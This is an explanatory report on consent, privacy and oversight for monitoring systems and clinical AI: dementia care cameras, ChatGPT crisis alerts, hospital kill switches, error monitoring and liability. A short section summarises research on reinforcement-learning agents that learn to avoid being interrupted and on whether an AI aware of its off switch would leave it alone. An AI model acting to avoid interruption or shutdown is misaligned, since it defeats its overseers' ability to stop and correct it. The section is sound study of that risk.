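A person with dementia may be able to make some decisions and not others, or be able to decide in the morning but not at night. NHS England's guidance, which covers mental health wards, including those for older people, therefore requires staff to assess capacity at the time of each decision. If the patient can decide, staff must ask for consent. If not, they must ask someone with legal authority, such as an attorney the patient appointed earlier. If no one has that authority, staff and family decide together what is in the patient's best interests. If the patient later regains capacity, staff must ask again.

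The guidance also rules out using a technology on everyone in a ward by default, as does the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Use of digital monitoring technology in mental health settings* (2025). The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care in England, applies similar rules to care homes. Its *Using surveillance in your care service* says homes must tell everyone affected by surveillance and may need their consent. Homes may use hidden cameras only rarely, for a pressing reason and a short time. HCPA, an association of care providers, tells homes to make and record a separate best-interests decision for each resident who cannot consent.

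In practice, relatives often decide. In a small Danish hospital study, 39 of 44 patients needed a relative to consent for them. How staff ask also matters. Stephen and colleagues report that few patients agreed to video monitoring at one hospital that sought consent, while few refused at hospitals that treated it as standard care unless someone objected. The difference probably reflects the default more than what patients wanted.

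Guidance alone may not change much. NSUN, a British network of people who have used mental health services, called NHS England's principles "vague and disappointing" because the principles did not halt the spread of camera systems and were not binding on hospitals. Some patients had chosen to sleep in a bathroom or corridor to avoid the cameras, according to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*.

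### Where a monitoring system could pause

On the Korean ward, drawing the curtains for a procedure puts the camera in a "privacy mode" that blurs the picture further. This is a good trigger for a pause during intimate care because the nurse or patient controls it with a movement they would make anyway. If opening the curtains also restores the picture, nobody has to remember to restart the monitoring. The pause is riskier when a resident washes or dresses alone than when a carer is in the room. Four of the 74 falls in the Japanese home happened during dressing. A bed or floor sensor could stay on then. A resident with dementia may forget the curtain, so the home also needs fixed rules, such as the Korean hospital's rule against cameras in bathrooms.

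Before the system shares data with family, the resident should decide whether to allow it, if she is able to. If she isn't, the decision belongs to someone with legal authority or to a best-interests meeting. In England, a son or daughter has no automatic right to make it, and the relative who wants the data should not be the only one to approve the request. Meanwhile, staff can give the family the news they normally would, including a phone call about any injury. By waiting, the family loses reassurance and perhaps an early sign of neglect. A week's delay is usually acceptable, because the home can share the data later.

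Decisions about restricting movement are more urgent. Suppose software can lock a door when it predicts that a resident will fall or wander. A nurse may have to act within seconds to stop someone from walking into traffic, but a standing restriction needs a lawful decision that it is necessary and proportionate. Until that decision is made, the safest default is usually to leave the door unlocked and have a carer walk with the resident. Waiting can still lead to injury, particularly at night, when few staff are on duty.

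The benefit of restriction is easy to overestimate, though. Stephen and colleagues cite trials in which alarms that sounded when patients left a bed or chair did not reduce hospital falls, and describe harms including disturbed sleep, agitation and a feeling of confinement. A voice through a speaker can also be frightening, and one Canadian hospital programme excluded patients with a history of hearing voices from a system that let remote staff talk to patients.

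An objection from the resident is the clearest trigger. If she has capacity, her refusal should normally be final. If she doesn't, pulling off a sensor or covering a camera should still pause that device until someone reviews the decision to use it. Staff can check on her in person in the meantime, though this may wake her, and they may find a fall later than the sensor would have. But requiring proof of capacity before a pause would let monitoring continue for the people who find it hardest to object.

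Ignoring an objection can defeat the purpose of the device. Stephen and colleagues describe a hospital patient who asked staff to cover a camera that was switched off. Hospital policy didn't allow this. The patient came to distrust the staff and threatened to leave against medical advice, so the policy put the patient's treatment at risk.

### When a chatbot alerts someone

Chatbot companies face a similar problem when a user seems suicidal. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, by the estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). In May 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional feature that lets adults name one person for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the steps:

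1. The user names an adult, who must accept within a week.
2. If software detects a possible serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the conversation, ideally within an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way. It includes no part of the conversation.

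The review is a gate with a sensible default, because ChatGPT encourages the user to contact that person or a crisis line while staff decide. The user learns of the review before it happens but consented only in advance, perhaps months earlier. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also get alerts. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. In September it said that for users under 18 it would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

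So far, the law requires less. New York's rules for AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. Neither requires an alert to a parent or friend.

OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not reflect what the user is experiencing, but gives no error rate. False alarms are hard to avoid, as an invented example shows. Suppose a million people have named a contact and 1,000 of them are in serious danger. The software flags 90% of those in danger and 1% of the rest, and reviewers then confirm 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms.

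| | In danger | Not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by software | 900 | 9,990 |
| Contact alerted | 810 | about 500 |

Most alerts are correct when reviewers check them, but without reviewers, about eleven contacts would get a false alarm for every contact who got a correct alert. Detection software may be much less accurate than this in practice, and ChatGPT Health's crisis banner was erratic in tests.

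The case for alerts is that death is irreversible and a friend may be able to help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died by suicide. An alert could have given her family information they didn't have.

The case for confidentiality is that some people confide in a chatbot because nobody else will find out. If they expect an alert, they may say nothing, and the chatbot can't direct them to help. A false alarm can also damage a relationship or expose a teenager to a parent who is part of the problem.

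Letting adults name a contact in advance answers much of the confidentiality objection, since they choose both the feature and the person. But it also means the feature will reach fewer people. Someone who hides their thoughts from everyone may never name a contact, and NPR notes that the feature may be hard to set up during a crisis. The strongest test would compare people who were offered the feature with people who were not, and measure both suicide attempts and how openly users talked about suicide.

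### What the reviewer has to see

In the invented example, the reviewers prevented about 9,500 false alerts to friends, but to do so they had to read nearly 10,000 private conversations of people who were not in danger. In the formula for weighing a pause, this loss of privacy counts against holding each case, as the delay does.

Checking a fall alert intrudes on privacy in the same way. When the Korean system raises an alert, the video of that room automatically expands on the nurses' screen, so every false alarm also lets someone see the patients inside. Measuring accuracy can be even more intrusive. Two researchers had to review recordings of residents in their own bedrooms to find out that the AI in the Japanese home had missed nearly half the falls.

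People who ask for human oversight may not have this drawback in mind. Of the Reddit posts about health AI that Nayan and colleagues studied, 31.6% raised human oversight and only 1.7% raised personally identifiable information.

Designers can protect privacy by showing reviewers less. Some fall systems display a stick figure or silhouette, and the Korean hospital blurs its video and deletes recordings after a day. But reviewers may then miss more. Staff in the Danish study sometimes turned cameras away from patients' faces and then could not see their emotions or attempts to communicate. Seeing more was useful at a British hospital, whose policy was to assume that patients had hit their heads in any fall nobody saw and to check on them every 15 minutes. Replaying a recording let staff rule out a head injury and leave the patient to rest.

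A reasonable compromise is to reveal information in stages. A nurse could see a stick figure first and open the full image only if the figure was unclear, and the system would log who opened it and why. This approach would work less well for medication decisions, since a pharmacist needs the full record to catch a wrong dose.

### Patients who don't know that AI assessed them

Patients can't object to an AI assessment or ask for a human one if they don't know it took place. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) argues that such undisclosed assessments are already common in sub-Saharan Africa. In Tanzania, tuberculosis programmes use software called CAD4TB to read chest X-rays where there are no radiologists. According to the paper, nobody tells patients that software read the X-ray or how often it is wrong, and patients have no formal way to ask for a human reading.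 The paper finds the same gap in Zambia, where AI screens for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis, and in Ghana, where people describe their symptoms to chatbots on mobile phones.

In an early Tanzanian study, CAD4TB had an area under the curve of 0.84, meaning that it would score a random patient with tuberculosis higher than a random person without it 84% of the time. A patient it wrongly clears goes home untreated and may infect others.

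Brown and Yamoah propose that patients should know about the AI and consent to it, that a human should always be able to override it, and that explanations should suit the patient's language and education. Their evidence comes mainly from deployment guides and validation studies, and they say nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about these systems. Some clinics may therefore explain more than the documents suggest.

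Their proposals also differ greatly in how hard they are to carry out. Telling a patient that a computer will read the X-ray takes a minute, but providing a human reading is much harder in a clinic that bought the software because it had no radiologist. A patient who waited days for that reading could be infectious the whole time. A better default would be to go ahead with a sputum test, which looks for the bacteria directly, while someone elsewhere reads the X-ray.

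Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a person. The requirement does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. If a busy doctor approves a message after only a glance, the patient may not be told that AI wrote it, and so may not know to ask for a more careful check.

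## Who can switch off an AI system already in use, and what happens then?

A clinician who rejects an AI system's output protects one patient, but if a fault affects many patients, somebody has to decide whether to turn the system off for all of them. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI turned off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020. This is the warning system that Sánchez describes as missing two-thirds of cases of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). COVID-19 can cause fever and fast breathing, as sepsis does, and the model had begun to raise spurious alerts.

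Other hospitals saw a similar surge. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%.

Michigan's patients probably lost little when the alerts stopped, so stopping them was an easier choice than stopping a more useful tool would be. Sánchez describes an evaluation based on the hospital's own earlier records. In just 7% of sepsis cases, the model had flagged a patient whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics.

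### What a hospital needs before it can stop a tool

To halt a tool in use, a hospital needs a measure it monitors, a limit set in advance, a named person with the authority to act, a technical way to turn the tool off, and a way to treat patients without it.

The error rate is the most relevant measure, but it is slow to produce because someone has to check the tool's outputs against each patient's actual condition. Hospitals can count alerts or rejected recommendations much faster. At the 24 hospitals, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, which staff could have noticed without checking any diagnoses. But a count can also rise for a good reason, such as an outbreak of real infections.

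If a hospital decides what should trigger action only after a problem appears, people who have invested in the AI tool can easily find reasons to wait. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes predefined triggers for recalibrating, suspending or retiring a tool. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends reassessing a tool after a new software version, a new device or a change in the patient population, without waiting for errors.

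The person who sees the problem must also be able to act on it. Utah's medical board could ask the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot but could not order it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a radiology example in which senior radiologists and safety staff have the authority to suspend or restrict the AI. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) says, "Governance that can't say no isn't governance." A committee that meets once a month can't stop a tool overnight, so one solution is to let a senior clinician on duty pause it and leave the decision to restart it to the committee.

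Some health systems now plan the technical side of switching off an AI system before they launch it. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports this approach at Parkview Health in Indiana, among others. UCHealth in Colorado gives its administrative AI agents an immediate kill switch, strict permissions and no access to ordering, according to an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). The restrictions make the switch more useful, because an agent that can't place orders leaves fewer half-finished actions behind. If an agent can place orders, a hospital that switches it off must also find the queued orders and messages and decide what to do with each one.

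The last requirement, working without the tool, depends mostly on staffing. Suppose a hospital turns off software that renews 100 warfarin prescriptions each working day. At six minutes each, a pharmacist would need ten hours a day to do the renewals. A pharmacist with seven hours available can do 70, so the backlog grows by 30 a day. If patients ask for a renewal five working days before their tablets run out, those who ask after about the twelfth working day will run out before the pharmacist reaches them. The hospital therefore has less than three weeks to repair the software or find more staff.

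Starting with a small pilot makes an AI system easier to stop, because most staff are still doing the task the old way if the pilot fails. *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that WakeMed, in North Carolina, begins with pilots among a few interested clinicians.

### Noticing that an error rate has doubled

Suppose a tool has made errors in 2% of its outputs since launch, and after an update the rate rises to 4%. The hospital checks a random sample of outputs and acts if the number of errors reaches a limit. A sample of 100 would contain about two errors on average before the update and four after it, but four errors can easily occur by chance at the old rate. A larger sample distinguishes the two rates more reliably.

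| Cases checked | Act at this many errors | Chance of a false alarm (rate still 2%) | Chance of noticing (rate now 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 200 | 8 | 5% | 55% |
| 400 | 13 | 6% | 81% |
| 800 | 23 | 6% | 96% |

About 400 cases therefore give the hospital a good chance of noticing. If the tool handles 1,000 patients a month and the hospital checks outputs only after patients have received them, the share it checks determines how many are harmed in the meantime:

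| Share of outputs checked | Time to check 400 cases | Extra errors in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 months | 160 |
| 20% | 2 months | 40 |
| All | 12 days | 8 |

In practice, reviewers would need to check more cases than this, because they miss some errors. If they catch only 60% of errors, true rates of 2% and 4% would appear as 1.2% and 2.4%, and they would need about two-thirds more cases to have the same chance of noticing the difference. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) warns that reviewing every message tires clinicians, while ad hoc review is likely to miss important kinds of failure. A hospital could combine a random sample, which gives a fair estimate of the error rate, with extra checks on the riskiest cases.

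*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also points out that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital, with one generation of devices or for one group of patients. Suppose a tenth of patients go through a new scanner, and the error rate for them rises from 2% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 2.8%, and a check of 400 cases would miss the change about two times in three. This can happen even if nobody alters the model, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems among the causes.

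A hospital with 20 tools that were all working as before would still get about one false alarm in each round of 400 checks per tool. Shutting a tool down each time would be wasteful, so the hospital could respond to a first alarm by going back to reviewing every output while staff check a larger sample. Liu and Liu similarly propose controls that include downgrading a system's authority as well as suspending it. A sudden run of serious injuries would justify stopping a tool at once, without waiting for 400 cases.

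Few published accounts describe monitoring of this kind. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The paper's title goes further than this finding, because a hospital can monitor a tool without reporting that it does so. The wider literature has a similar gap. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found limited evidence from systems in routine care and concluded that oversight after deployment was incompletely specified and unevenly practised.

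*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent inside an electronic health record, with continuous technical monitoring and feedback from the clinicians who use it. The paper presents this as evidence that continuous oversight is feasible, but says that working examples remain rare.

Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, warns that a decline in a model's performance can go unnoticed for months, which is what one would calculate for a hospital that checks 5% of outputs. It can also be unclear who must monitor and correct clinical AI. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum" and includes the Epic sepsis model among the documented cases.

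### What happens to care after the tool is off

A tool with a 4% error rate may still be better than what replaces it. Turning it off prevents about ten errors per 1,000 patients if clinicians working alone make errors in 3% of cases, but adds about ten if they make errors in 5%. Hospitals often lack the evidence for this comparison. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

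A hospital that measured its clinicians' error rate before buying the tool can't assume the rate has stayed the same, because people may lose a skill they no longer practise. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the AI, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

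| Colonoscopies | Patients | Doctors found an adenoma in |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

After doctors began using AI, their adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If lost skill caused the whole fall, turning the AI off would leave them missing adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before they had it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

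The main objection is that other things changed too. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection with the AI was lower than detection before it arrived, which is odd if the AI helps and loss of skill is the only problem. That difference could be due to chance, but a general fall in detection caused by a heavier workload or healthier patients would also explain it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to keep working without it, then test both groups without it.

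*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. At the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, staff must be able to do a task without AI before they may use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This rule ensures that staff have the skill at the start, but not that they keep it. Regular sessions without the AI would give them practice and let the hospital see how well they would do if it had to turn the tool off. However, patients in those sessions would go without any benefit the AI provides.

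Computer outages show what happens when hospitals have to return to manual work without warning. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) searched about 80,000 safety reports from American hospitals and found 76 connected with an outage of the record system. Nearly half were about laboratory tests, and staff often had trouble identifying samples or communicating results. In 46% of the 76 reports, the hospital either had no backup procedure or had one that staff didn't follow. Staff probably reported only some of the problems, and outages that went smoothly would produce no reports, so the 46% doesn't apply to outages in general.

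Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment, can put patients' lives at risk. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) found that among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. Such an attack can disable laboratories, scanners and records together, so turning off one AI tool should do much less damage. A hospital can also schedule the shutdown for a quiet morning and bring in extra staff first.

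Team8's *Healthcare Cyber Resilience* (2026) argues that health care has largely assumed that failures will be rare and that staff can go back to manual work. It contrasts this with the payments company Visa, which deliberately breaks its own systems to test recovery. Team8 is an investment firm, but testing recovery this way is a sound idea. If a hospital turned off its prescription software for one planned day, it would find out whether the pharmacist really needs six minutes for each renewal.

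### Learning agents that avoid interruption

Most medical AI doesn't learn while it is in use, but a system that did could learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines this problem in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. In one example, a robot gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, people shut it down outside and carry it in, so it may learn to expect less reward from going out and stay indoors. Whether this happens depends on how the robot updates its estimates of the reward each action will lead to. Q-learning values an action as if the system will make the best available choice afterwards, so an interruption that forces a different choice doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, another common method, uses the choice that actually follows, so interruptions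 do lower the estimate, but the paper shows that a small change to the method fixes this. The proofs assume that the system is left uninterrupted often enough to keep exploring its options indefinitely. They also treat an interruption as an outside override of the system's choices, so they don't establish that a system that knows about its off switch and can plan around it will leave the switch alone.

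### Legal duties to make a stop possible

Article 22 of the GDPR and the American coverage laws deal with individual decisions. The EU's AI Act also regulates the system that makes them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

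Article 26 applies to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system in line with its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights (including privacy and dignity) at risk, they must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

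These articles cover most of what a hospital needs to stop a tool, including monitoring, authority and a technical means. They don't set an error limit or specify what care patients should get while the system is off. In the law, the engineers' term "safe state" refers to the system, not the patient, so prescription software that has halted as Article 14 requires may still leave a patient without warfarin.

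The duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The December 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public health care. The August 2028 date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices.

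American device law relies more on action after a problem appears. If a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. Manufacturers usually recall products voluntarily before the FDA orders them to, as Tandem did with its insulin pump app. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but the rule doesn't require them to measure an AI tool's error rate. The error rate could double from 2% to 4% and go unreported if nobody connected the injuries with the software.

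The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Even a strict framework would cover only software that legally counts as a medical device. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the devices. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and not impose monitoring duties that add work regardless of a product's risk.

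Both vendors and hospitals have good reasons to monitor. A vendor that supplies 20 hospitals needs only 20 checked cases from each to reach 400, so it can spot a faulty update much sooner than any one hospital could. But pooling the cases would hide the fault with the new scanner if only one hospital had bought it. Hospitals also have the patient records needed to judge whether an output was wrong.

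### Who is responsible for stopping, or for not stopping

Doctors in the United States can face a malpractice claim whether they follow harmful AI advice or ignore helpful advice. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "double bind". A hospital could face a similar problem when deciding whether to turn off a doubtful tool entirely. A patient whom the tool harms may sue if the hospital leaves it running, and a patient whose cancer the tool would have found may sue if the hospital turns it off.

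In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American physicians, published a framework for dividing up this responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives distinct duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, and that the AMA argues physicians shouldn't be expected to protect patients from AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These clauses can make a customer cover the vendor's costs when a patient sues.

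In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA says a hospital or insurer that requires staff to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result.

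The AMA's members would benefit from these rules, but the argument about required tools is strong. A doctor can reject a recommendation but can't turn off a tool that the hospital requires, and sees too few cases to measure its error rate. The hospital can turn the tool off and measure its error rate. Making the hospital responsible would give it a reason to monitor the tool and to have a working off switch.

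Broad legal protection for doctors is harder to defend. If doctors bore no responsibility for anything they approved, they would have less reason to read it carefully. Vendors can also avoid responsibility under current law by leaving the final decision to a doctor. Bettelheim describes a case in Alabama, brought over a death, in which the developer of a heart screening tool wasn't held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

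Liability can discourage a hospital from looking for problems with an AI tool. If the hospital finds that the tool's error rate has reached 4% and keeps using it, its own records could help a patient prove negligence, while a hospital that never checked would have no such records. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by making failure to monitor a ground for liability in itself, and by giving some protection to hospitals that follow a plan written before launch. The protection would have to cover decisions to keep a tool running as well as decisions to stop it, or hospitals would turn off useful tools to avoid lawsuits.
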